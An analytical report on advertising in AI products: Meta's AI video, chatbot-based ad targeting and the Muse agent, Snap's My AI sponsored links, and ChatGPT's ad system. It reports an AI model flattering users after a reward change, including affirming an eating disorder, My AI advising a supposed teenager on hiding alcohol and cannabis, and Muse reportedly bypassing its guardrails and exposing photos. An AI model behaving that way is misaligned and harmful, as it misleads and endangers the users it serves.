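On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said the number of people generating media in Meta AI each day had tripled in a year. She did not say how many people that was, how many made videos rather than images, or how many posted them. The number could have risen from 30 million to 90 million, or from one million to three million, which would make little difference to a company with 3.5 billion daily users. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone watched the results or spent more time in Meta's apps because of them. On the break-even calculation above, tripling the number of people generating clips could simply triple the cost.

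In October, Li had reported that media generation in the Meta AI app had risen more than tenfold since Vibes launched. Vibes is a feed built around generation, so some increase was almost certain. She also said in January that nearly 10% of the Reels people viewed each day were made with Edits, Meta's video-editing app. But people can use Edits on footage they filmed themselves, so that figure does not measure AI-generated video.

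The strongest claim on the January call was about AI dubbing, which translates the speech in existing videos. Li said hundreds of millions of people watched AI-translated videos every day, in nine languages, and that this was already adding to time spent on Instagram. Meta did not say how much time it added or how it measured the effect. Li's use of the word "incremental" suggests the claim came from an A/B test, which would be much better evidence than a count of viewers, many of whom would have watched something else instead.

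Dubbing is also much more economical than generating new clips. Meta can choose a video that has already done well in one language, pay once to translate it, and show it to millions of people who could not have followed the original. Little of the money goes to videos nobody wants, and dubbing helps most where good videos in the viewer's language are scarce. It can increase ad revenue without inviting people to make pictures of strangers, though a bad translation could still make a speaker appear to say something they didn't.

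### Likenesses, copyright and deception

Sora's likeness feature required a person's permission, but people who gave it could not control every scene. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, let others use his likeness, and users made clips of him shoplifting computer chips from a Target store. People who have died cannot give permission, and in October 2025 OpenAI stopped users from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones.

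OpenAI also tightened its limits on anime and other characters after rightsholders complained. It then tried to legitimise some of this content through a licence with Disney. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* quotes a plan for fans to make videos with Disney characters from early 2026 and for Disney+ to show a selection. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave up the $1 billion deal when it closed Sora. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by Sora's videos still had no redress. Closing the app did not remove copies already circulating elsewhere.

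Vibes did not let people put themselves in videos at first, but Meta later added the option. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, people can choose who may use their likeness, receive a notification when someone does, and delete the result. X offered none of these protections when it launched Grok's image editor. One setting lets anyone on Vibes or Meta AI use a person's likeness. If that person later blocks someone, clips the blocked user has already made stay up until the person shown deletes them.

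Such limits should cost an advertising-funded feed little revenue. The feed already has far more clips than anyone can watch, so when Meta blocks one made without consent, the ranking system shows the viewer another that is nearly as appealing. The loss becomes serious only if the harmful clips hold attention unusually well. Clips of celebrities in shocking situations may do so, but Meta has not published a comparison with other clips.

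Deception is more closely tied to how Meta makes money. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* notes that viewers cannot always tell realistic AI video from real footage. People watching Vibes have less reason to mistake one for the other, because Meta allows only AI-generated videos there. Cross-posting a clip to Reels puts it beside ads, but also among videos that people filmed, where viewers need a clear label to tell that it is artificial.

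### What viewers want and how platforms have responded

Critics often call mass-produced, low-quality AI content "slop". Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, questioned whether the TikTok model could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. Stratechery's writer found Vibes "genuinely compelling" but soon tired of Sora. The fall in Sora's downloads is better evidence than these two reactions that many people lost interest. It does not show that they disliked AI video in general, since they may have kept watching it on TikTok or Instagram.

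Comments are not a reliable guide either. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examined how people discussed realism and ownership under Sora videos, but it covered only public comments in English, so it missed people who scrolled past without commenting or stopped opening the app. Watch time includes viewers who don't comment, but it can overstate how much they liked a video. Someone may watch an odd clip to the end, regret it, and open the app less often the next month.

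Other platforms have taken steps that could limit AI-generated content. YouTube clarified in July 2025 that mass-produced, repetitive videos could not earn a share of its ad revenue, though creators could still use AI. Pinterest began letting people ask for fewer AI-generated images in some categories that October, and TikTok announced a slider for the amount of AI content in November. YouTube's rule reduces the financial reward for uploading clips in bulk, while the Pinterest and TikTok settings mainly help people who know about them and choose to change them.

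Advertising can also give platforms a reason to limit AI content, because low-quality clips may drive away viewers or make advertisers worry about brand safety. Meta has similar reasons to promote original posts, which made up 75% of Instagram's recommendations in the United States by the end of 2025, up 10 percentage points in a quarter. But a new AI clip can be original in the sense that it was not copied, so promoting original posts does not necessarily reduce how much AI video people see.

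## Selling advertising on chatbot conversations: Snapchat's My AI and Meta AI

Chatbots lack the slots between clips where video feeds show ads. A platform that wants advertising money from conversations can put ads in the replies or choose the ads people see elsewhere based on what they type. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, tried ads in replies in 2023. Meta began using conversations to choose ads in December 2025.

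### Sponsored links in My AI

Snap released its chatbot, My AI, to paying Snapchat+ subscribers in February 2023. *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot* (Papachristou, 2023) reports that it ran on OpenAI's GPT technology and that Snap pinned it to the top of the chat tab, above people's conversations with friends. In April, Snap began offering it free to all of its more than 750 million monthly users. Snap's *Evolving My AI with Sponsored Links powered by Microsoft Advertising* (2023) reports that over 150 million people, about a fifth of Snapchat's users, had sent it more than 10 billion messages. That is an average of about 67 messages each, though many people may have tried it only once and a few may have used it constantly.

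Snap offered advertisers a test of paid links in My AI a month after the chatbot's free release, according to ETCentric's *Snap Promotes ‘My AI’ Sponsored Links Tests, New Ad Slots*. Engadget's *Snapchat is bringing ads to Spotlight and ‘My AI’* notes that Snap's ad business had been doing badly in the preceding months, so the company had a reason to hurry. In September it announced that Microsoft would supply the ads. The system matched words in a conversation to relevant promotions. In Social Media Today's example, a question about "haircare" produced a link to a hair product.

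A sponsored link in My AI is more like a search ad than a feed ad because it reaches someone who has just shown interest in the product, and advertisers usually pay more for that. MediaPost's *Microsoft Advertising Powers Sponsored Links In Snap My AI Chatbot* reports that advertisers' mobile impressions rose by more than 15% in early tests and that Snap would not show the links to anyone under 18. Impressions count how often ads are displayed, so the increase doesn't show how many people saw them or how much Snap earned.

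Whether the links could pay for the chatbot depends on how often people talk about things they might buy. Links cover the computing costs if

*share of replies with a link × revenue per link ≥ inference cost per reply*

If a reply costs 0.1 cents, as in the worked example for Meta, and a link earns Snap 1 cent on average, one reply in ten must include a link for the links to cover the cost of the replies. If only one in 20 did, the 10 billion messages would have brought in $5 million and cost $10 million to answer. Snap said "millions" of people used My AI for recommendations on subjects such as food, beauty and shopping, but those people could be a small part of the 150 million.

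Snap did not report revenue from the links separately, and in September 2023 it still described them as an early experiment. Its total revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2023, almost the same as in 2022. The $5 million in the example would be about 0.1% of the 2023 total, so My AI could have reached a fifth of Snapchat's users without visibly affecting Snap's results.

### The backlash and the regulators

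Many users did not want My AI. In one week of April 2023, about three-quarters of Snapchat's reviews in the American App Store gave the app one star, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Snap, which had first charged people to use My AI, now let only paying Snapchat+ subscribers remove it from the top of their chat list. People who write reviews are more annoyed than average, but the count of messages overstates interest in the chatbot, because it includes people who typed something only because the chatbot was in the way.

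Adults who tested My AI also found that it gave teenagers poor advice. A Washington Post columnist told it he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it suggested ways to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis.

In October 2023 Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a preliminary notice that Snap might have failed to assess My AI's privacy risks properly before launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering the chatbot in Britain until it had done an adequate assessment. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. By then My AI had been available to everyone for a year. The case therefore did Snap little harm, although the regulator warned other companies that it expected them to assess such risks before launch.

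In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department, alleging that My AI had exposed young users to risks and harm. A referral asks the department to consider suing and is not a finding that a company broke the law. The commission did not publish the complaint, so outsiders could not judge the evidence. Snap called the allegations inaccurate and said the commission had identified no tangible harm. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who opposed the complaint, became the commission's chair a few days later, which made the agency less likely to press the matter.

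Both cases concerned the chatbot and how Snap had released it, rather than the sponsored links. Snap had excluded minors from the links, so making My AI more cautious with minors would have lost it little direct ad revenue. A slower launch would have hurt Snap more, because rivals were also releasing chatbots and Snap wanted its users to try My AI first.

### From a question to a higher bid

On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the ads and recommended posts they see, starting on December 16. Meta could therefore make money from the conversations without showing ads in them. Meta said more than a billion people used the assistant every month, according to PPC Land.

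Suppose someone asks Meta AI which trails near home suit a beginner. Meta records the question. Naidu (2025) found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers prompts, replies, the actions people request and their feedback. Meta's systems infer an interest in hiking and link it to the person's account. The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* says that someone who discusses hiking with Meta AI can expect more hiking ads, posts and groups.

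The next time this person opens Instagram, Meta predicts how likely they are to respond to each available ad. A boot shop, like the shop in the earlier example, might be able to afford $40 in advertising for each sale. If the conversation raises Meta's estimate of the chance of a sale from one in 4,000 to one in 1,000, Meta's software can use the $40 limit to raise the shop's bid from 1 cent to 4 cents. The shop doesn't need to see the conversation or know that it happened.

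Meta's gain depends on the other bidders. The table assumes that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Two general advertisers, say a bank and a food company, always bid 1.5 and 1.4 cents.

| Situation | Highest bid | Price Meta receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 1.5 cents (bank) | 1.4 cents |
| After it, with one boot shop bidding | 4 cents (boot shop) | 1.5 cents |
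| After it, with a rival shop bidding 3 cents | 4 cents (boot shop) | 3 cents |

If only one shop wants to reach hikers, it gets nearly all of the benefit, but if two do, Meta's revenue from the impression more than doubles. In Meta's real auction, an ad's quality for the viewer also counts, but competition has the same effect. Conversations about things that many companies sell, such as holidays, insurance and clothes, should therefore be most valuable to Meta.

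Chatbot conversations are also worth less to Meta when it already knows what a person is interested in. Someone who follows ten hiking pages will see ads for boots anyway. A conversation is most valuable when it reveals a new plan, or a detail such as a budget or a date, before the person has liked or clicked on anything related to it.

A small average improvement would still be worth a lot. A billion people are about 27% of Meta's daily users. If their conversations raised the price of the ads they see by 1%, Meta would gain roughly $170 million a quarter at its third-quarter rate. This estimate is rough because some of the billion live in countries where Meta does not use conversations for ads. Unlike the gain from extra screen time in the earlier example, this gain would require no extra impressions.

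Meta has not published the policy's actual effect. Its average price per ad rose 6% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 12% in the first quarter of 2026, the first full quarter under the new policy. The timing is consistent with the policy raising prices, but Meta was also improving its ad ranking, and exchange rates and the economy affect prices too. Comparing countries with and without the policy would be more informative, if the comparison accounted for those other changes.

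### Exclusions, objections and Meta's answers

Meta said it would not choose ads based on conversations about religion, health, political views, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. This policy reduces one incentive to encourage harmful conversations. If someone tells the chatbot about their depression, Meta cannot use that conversation to choose ads, though it can still benefit if the person returns to the app more often.

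The exclusion is hard to apply when a conversation mixes excluded and permitted topics. A person who asks for gentle walks after a heart attack, for example, has mentioned both health and hiking. Meta could discard the whole conversation, or keep the interest in walking and drop the reason for it. If it keeps the interest, the person may still see ads for supportive shoes and heart-rate monitors because of what they said about their illness.

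The policy also does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, according to Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* (2025). Privacy law is probably the reason. Meta still offers its assistant in Europe, so it can evidently run the product without using conversations for ads.

Elsewhere, people could not opt out, according to Storyboard18 and EMARKETER's *Meta will tap AI conversations to personalize ads, raising new privacy questions*. They could influence which ads they saw through settings such as Ads Preferences. People who used Meta AI on WhatsApp could also keep those conversations from affecting ads on Facebook and Instagram by not linking their WhatsApp account to either one. Otherwise, the only reliable way to avoid the policy was to stop using the assistant. By August 2026, Meta had added an Incognito Mode to the Meta AI app for conversations that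 Meta cannot read, but it could still use other data people shared with the app to target ads, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026).

The revised policy may affect even people who never use the assistant. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, points out that it covers information that others give the AI about a user, including messages. If someone asks Meta AI what to buy a friend who is expecting a baby, Meta can learn about the pregnancy without the friend having any say. The policy allows Meta to collect such information, but this does not prove that Meta uses it to choose the friend's ads.

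On October 30, 2025, a coalition of 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend the practice (EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025)). The commission did not stop Meta from introducing it on schedule. One critic told Fortune (2025) that Meta was exploiting an "illusion of privacy", since people tell a chatbot things they would never post. The critic also worried that the chatbot might start nudging people to disclose details that make them easier to target.

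Meta mainly replied that it already uses posts, likes and follows in this way, and that conversations would help it improve recommendations. That is a fair description of the ad system, but it does not address the first objection, because people choose what to post knowing that others will see it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot looks private. Excluding some topics partly addresses that objection but does little about nudging, since a question such as "What's your budget?" is both helpful to the user and valuable to an advertiser. There is no public evidence that Meta has trained its assistant to seek such details for advertising. But if it tested new versions of the assistant partly on ad revenue, Meta could end up choosing versions that ask more of these questions without anyone having planned it.

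Using conversations for ads could also make them less informative. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. People often say they will protect their privacy and then carry on as before, so the real share is probably lower. But Meta gains nothing from conversations that people avoid having, so it has some commercial reason for restraint. The paper also reports that Senator Markey has introduced a bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

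Meta's use of chatbot conversations to select ads on Instagram is the clearest case so far of advertising shaping an AI feature, because neither selling subscriptions nor competing with ChatGPT would require it.

### Muse and what it can see

Muse, Meta's personal agent, can learn much more about a person than the assistant can. It can browse the web, fill in forms, send email, book travel and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) is dated September 8, and the Associated Press reported the launch the same day (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). A later Associated Press article by Veiga dates the launch to August, apparently by mistake, perhaps because Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay about personal agents that month.

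Muse was at first available only to adults in the United States. Zuckerberg told investors that by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, and that a quarter of them used it every day (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

Users decide which services to connect to Muse. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* lists email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home devices among the options. An inbox alone may show where someone is travelling, what they have bought and which bills they have not paid. Muse can also use activity from Meta's own apps, for instance to turn a recipe saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

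Each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user before sensitive actions such as a purchase. Meta (2026) says Muse cannot see passwords or card details, and that it does not share conversations or data from the virtual machine with Meta's ad systems. Meta can use people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out.

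Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, argues that Meta could change its promise about ads because it is a policy rather than a technical limit. At launch, Meta planned to release a confidential version by the end of the year, with a key that only the user holds. Meta could not read anything in that version, so the promise would be much harder to reverse.

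The promise also has gaps. Zuckerberg told investors in October that users could connect Muse to Meta's other apps to make content and ads there more personal. This is compatible with the promise if data reaches the ad systems only when a user makes that connection, but it is unclear exactly what would pass between the apps. Many shops also send Meta records of their sales so that it can measure whether ads worked, so its ad systems could receive a record of a purchase made through Muse even if Muse shared nothing.

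Muse raised concerns beyond privacy from advertisers. Meta released it even though employees had objected internally, reporting that it bypassed its guardrails and exposed users' photographs (TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026)). In a statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that such agents could leak medical information or empty bank accounts. Competition to become the agent that people rely on explains the release better than immediate ad revenue does, since Muse carried no ads.

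### Fees instead of ads

Muse had no advertising at launch, and Meta offered subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month alongside a free version (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). In October Meta reserved its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, for subscribers (MediaPost, *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants*, 2026). But Zuckerberg expects most of the money to come from transactions. At Meta's annual conference in September he said Meta would profit over time by "taking a small fee" from them (Reece, *Muse’s mission*, 2026), and he later told investors that businesses would pay it.

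Zuckerberg said in October that Meta would try to earn money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with a new product, because of the computing costs and because people were already using it to shop (Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Muse can pay directly at more than a million businesses that accept Link, Stripe's payment service, and pays with a single-use virtual card elsewhere.

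Zuckerberg also predicted that Muse would eventually earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user. Meta has not announced the size of its fee on purchases. If the apps earn $300 per user and the average purchase is $200, each user would have to make 150 purchases a year to match that at a 1% fee, or 15 at a 10% fee.

| Fee | Revenue per $200 purchase | Purchases a year to earn $300 |
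|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | 150 |
| 3% | $6 | 50 |
| 10% | $20 | 15 |

With a very small fee, Meta could reach the target only if people let Muse do most of their shopping. At 10%, the target looks much easier to reach, but businesses would have more reason to refuse. Meta is working with companies including Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let people's agents deal directly with a shop's agent. Li admitted that adoption would probably be uneven because some businesses don't want to lose their direct relationship with customers. Some of the fees would also replace advertising revenue. If a shop used to spend $10 on Instagram ads to make a sale and now pays Meta $6 when Muse makes the same sale, Meta earns $4 less.

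Reece welcomes the change because ads, unlike a fee, reward a platform for holding people's attention. But a fee could give Meta a reason to favor shops that pay it more. Suppose two shops sell equally good coats, one for $200 with a 5% fee to Meta and the other for $180 with no fee. If Muse picks the cheaper coat, the user saves $20 and Meta misses out on a $10 fee. Charging every shop the same percentage would remove the reason to prefer one shop over another, but Meta would still earn more when people bought more expensive products or things they would not otherwise have bought. Muse makes unprompted suggestions, and a sample message in Meta's launch graphic offers to order Halloween costumes. In *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) raises the same concern about an assistant that people use for everything they buy.

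### Time saved and ads not seen

An agent can also reduce Meta's existing advertising revenue. Someone who would have spent an evening looking at sofas on Instagram and Facebook Marketplace can ask Muse to find one instead, and won't see the ads that would have appeared while they browsed. If a user's time in Meta's apps falls by 10%, the average price of the remaining ads must rise by about 11% to keep revenue the same. The information Muse has about the user could easily justify higher prices, but Meta can't use it to raise them as long as it keeps that information out of its ad systems.

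Higher ad prices also depend on ads still influencing what people buy. A sofa maker pays to show an ad to someone who may choose its sofa. If Muse chooses for that person by comparing prices and reviews, the ad is worth less to the sofa maker, however well Meta has matched it to the viewer.

The loss may still be small compared with the fees. If an American user worth $300 a year spends an hour a day in Meta's apps, which is again an assumption, each minute brings in about 1.4 cents. A 3% fee on one $200 purchase would make up for more than seven hours of lost viewing. Much of the time Muse saves would not have gone to Meta anyway, since people book flights and fill in forms on other companies' websites. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that agents would free up time for things people enjoy. If people spend some of that time on Instagram, Muse could increase the number of ads they see.

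## ChatGPT's move to advertising

Meta added chatbots to an existing advertising business. OpenAI did the reverse, and ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users when it began showing ads in February 2026. Ad sales therefore cannot explain what OpenAI did before then, although some managers may already have expected to sell ads. The best-documented mistake from that period is an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable.

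### The update that pleased too much

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and by the next day everyone had it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong, angry or about to do something rash. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

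A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals score them, for instance on whether they are correct, safe and likely to please the user. Training then makes high-scoring replies more common. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

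A small change in the weights can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall (0.77 to 0.63) if ratings count for 10% of the total, but the flattering one does (0.72 to 0.68) if they count for 40%. In this example, training pushes the model towards flattery once ratings count for more than a third of the total.

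Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion, and it launched the model because of the users' response. But the A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to get those ratings will usually get them in a test too, whether or not its advice is good.

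OpenAI watched the results for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, X took eight or nine days to impose its first limit on Grok's images. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over problems such as sycophancy or deception, even when A/B tests looked good.

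ChatGPT had no advertisers at the time, so a company can make its chatbot flatter people even without them. OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue or a growth target, but it lists "usage patterns" among the results the company looks at in A/B tests, so higher usage could count in favour of a new version.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the week the company began testing ads. She explained why in a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Citing earlier press reports, she writes that OpenAI was already optimising for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. She connects this with people becoming dependent on chatbots, including cases that psychiatrists have called "chatbot psychosis" and allegations that ChatGPT reinforced some users' suicidal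 thoughts.

A target for daily users could plausibly weaken safety decisions. If a less agreeable model gives better advice but 1% fewer people come back the next day, a team with that target has a reason to reject the model. But Hitzig does not name a safety measure that OpenAI dropped or delayed for this reason, and the link to flattery is her inference. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is stronger evidence of pressure to please users, because it is the company's own admission.

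### From "last resort" to a billion dollars

Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that chief executive Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" two years before the launch. The most likely reason for the change is cost. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that OpenAI, unlike its largest rivals, has no other business to cover the cost of serving free users. Premium subscriptions had been subsidising those users, and ads would cover part of that subsidy if they succeeded.

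OpenAI confirmed its plans for ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds AI-Generated Ad Creation to ChatGPT Ads Manager* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules for the first trial, which began on February 9. Only logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a cheap subscription, saw ads. The Plus, Pro, business and education plans had none. Free users could turn ads off by accepting fewer messages a day, but Go subscribers had to move to a more expensive plan to avoid them.

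The business grew quickly. In May OpenAI let smaller companies buy ads themselves through an online tool, and by August 11 it had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On August 31 OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported an annualised run rate of $1 billion, tens of thousands of advertisers and more than a billion weekly users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October 5, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

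Advertisers' results are harder to judge. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three dollars in sales for each dollar it spent on ads, but a company picks its best examples for an announcement. Days before the announcement, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes data showing that people clicked on the ads at a reasonable rate but problems emerged after the click.

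OpenAI has cut its ad prices, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that it has also brought in two companies that sell ad space across the internet. The unused space suggests that OpenAI's growth was limited more by demand from suitable advertisers than by how much people used ChatGPT. If so, longer conversations would add little revenue, because many of the extra ad slots would stay empty.

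### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

If someone asks ChatGPT how to furnish a small bedroom and says the bed must have drawers and cost less than $500, one system writes the reply and another looks for an ad. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how the ad system works.

It first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses both to find ads that might fit, perhaps for beds, mattresses and storage boxes. A language model trained for the purpose then interprets the conversation and proposes candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that this model takes into account intentions that emerge over several messages, so it could connect the drawers and the $500 limit even if the person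 mentioned them separately.

Other checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break OpenAI's policies, repeat one another or come from advertisers who have spent their budgets. An auction sets the placement and the price. Just before display, the system can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. ChatGPT shows the winning ad below the reply, with a label and a neutral introduction written by another model.

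OpenAI matches ads to conversations itself, even when another company brings in the advertiser. In AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Asad Awan of OpenAI says the company has to do the matching because it does not share the conversation. According to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, advertisers receive only combined figures about how their campaigns perform.

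OpenAI can learn what people look at on a shop's website after they leave ChatGPT, as Meta does through similar tools. *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, by the outside analyst Buchodi, examined internet traffic from people who had agreed to take part. It found that each ad carried four encrypted tokens, and that tracking code on the shop's website reported to OpenAI which products people viewed.

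AI Beat's *ChatGPT ad attribution loop* (2026) reports that the ads arrive in the same data stream as the answer text. This does not contradict OpenAI's account, since two separate systems can send their output through one connection.

OpenAI runs its ad auction outside the system that writes ChatGPT's answers, which makes it difficult for an advertiser to buy a mention in an answer. OpenAI could still choose between new versions of ChatGPT partly by how much ad revenue they bring in, and this could gradually steer conversations towards shopping, as it could with Meta's assistant. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this.

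### Which conversations carry no ads

OpenAI shows no ads to people who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are minors. It also keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. *How ChatGPT Ads Work*, an undated guide from Top Growth Marketing, says ads are also excluded from conversations about self-harm and child safety, from temporary chats and from OpenAI's Atlas browser. Someone who asks ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger should therefore see no ad beside the reply, and OpenAI would earn nothing directly from that conversation. It could still earn money later if the person came to rely on ChatGPT and saw ads when asking about holidays the next day.

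Health-related conversations are hard to identify. OpenAI has promoted the results of advertisers including WeightWatchers and Dose, a wellness brand, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A question about low-calorie dinners looks like a cooking question, but the person asking may have an eating disorder, and a weight-loss ad could harm them. OpenAI says its safeguards also keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. In this case, the safeguards would have to detect an eating disorder that the person may never have mentioned.

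DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that check placements for advertisers, are developing trials with OpenAI to evaluate these safeguards. Their customers mainly want to know whether a conversation is bad for their brand, rather than whether an ad is bad for the person reading it. A diet company, for example, may be happy to appear next to the question about dinners even if its ad is bad for the person who asked.

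### Ads while an image loads

On October 5, OpenAI announced larger, picture-based ads that would initially appear while ChatGPT generates an image. It planned to begin testing them in the United States later that month with a small group of advertisers. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes the format as bringing advertising to the processing time between prompts. Top Growth Marketing's guide had said that ads would not appear after image generation. The new ads appear during it, so OpenAI may not have broken an earlier rule, but it has started selling ad space in an activity that previously had none.

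Of the features in these cases, ChatGPT's image generation turns use into ad impressions most directly. A picture made with Grok on X earned ad revenue only if it kept people scrolling past nearby ads, and a clip from Meta's Vibes had to be selected for a feed. In ChatGPT, each image request creates a chance to show an ad while the user waits, even if the user never shares the image. The ad doesn't displace another ad, though some advertisers may pay for it with money they would have spent on text ads.

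OpenAI has published neither the price of these ads nor the number it expects to show. If it sold 50 million a day at 2 cents each, it would earn $365 million a year, more than a third of August's run rate. If each image cost 4 cents to generate, an ad with every image would cover half the cost, and OpenAI would still lose 2 cents on each additional image.

Refusing harmful requests would cost very little by comparison. If a ban on undressing real people removed 1% of those 50 million ads, OpenAI would lose $3.65 million a year in revenue but save the cost of generating the images. It would also not have to tell an advertiser that its products had appeared while ChatGPT was making a sexualised picture of a user's classmate. Brand safety favours stricter limits on this feature, and the lost ad revenue is too small to be a good argument against them.

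### About a dollar per user

A $1 billion run rate and a billion weekly users work out to about $1 per user a year. With October's 1.2 billion users, the same revenue would be 83 cents per user. But revenue had probably grown by then, since EconoTimes reports that ads reached 89 countries by October 22, up from just over 40 at the end of August.

Meta earns about $69 a year per daily user, but this is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's ad revenue per weekly user. ChatGPT's count includes people who use it only once a week, subscribers who see no ads, and people in countries where OpenAI had yet to launch them. If only a third of weekly users could see ads in August, and half of those used ChatGPT on a typical day, revenue would be $6 per daily user who could see ads, still less than a tenth of Meta's average. The gap is not surprising, since ChatGPT had carried ads for less than seven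 months and Meta has spent two decades learning to sell them.

At $1 per user per year, advertising gives OpenAI only a weak reason to make people talk for longer. Someone who sends 20 messages a week sends about 1,000 a year, so each message brings in about 0.1 cents. That equals the computing cost assumed earlier for a short reply from a small model, and long replies cost more. Still, before February, an extra message from someone who would never subscribe only cost OpenAI money, and now ad revenue can cover that cost.

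OpenAI's revenue goals would make advertising much more important to the company. AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes* reports that OpenAI has told investors it expects $100 billion in revenue within four years, and notes that Meta took 17 years to reach $100 billion in ad revenue. *Again, What About the AI Ads?* (Battelle, 2026) describes the goal specifically as $100 billion from advertising by 2030. With 1.2 billion users, that would be $83 per user, more than Meta now earns per daily user. The table shows how many ads each person would have to see at three illustrative prices.

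| Price per thousand ads | Ads per user to earn $1 a year | Ads per user to earn $83 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 a year | 23 a day |
| $30 | 33 a year | 8 a day |
| $60 | 17 a year | 4 a day |

Many people don't open ChatGPT every day, so regular users would see considerably more ads than these averages. OpenAI could reach the goal with fewer ads per user if it attracted more users or raised its ad prices, which companies usually do by improving targeting. Any of these would put OpenAI under more pressure to break its promises than it has faced so far.

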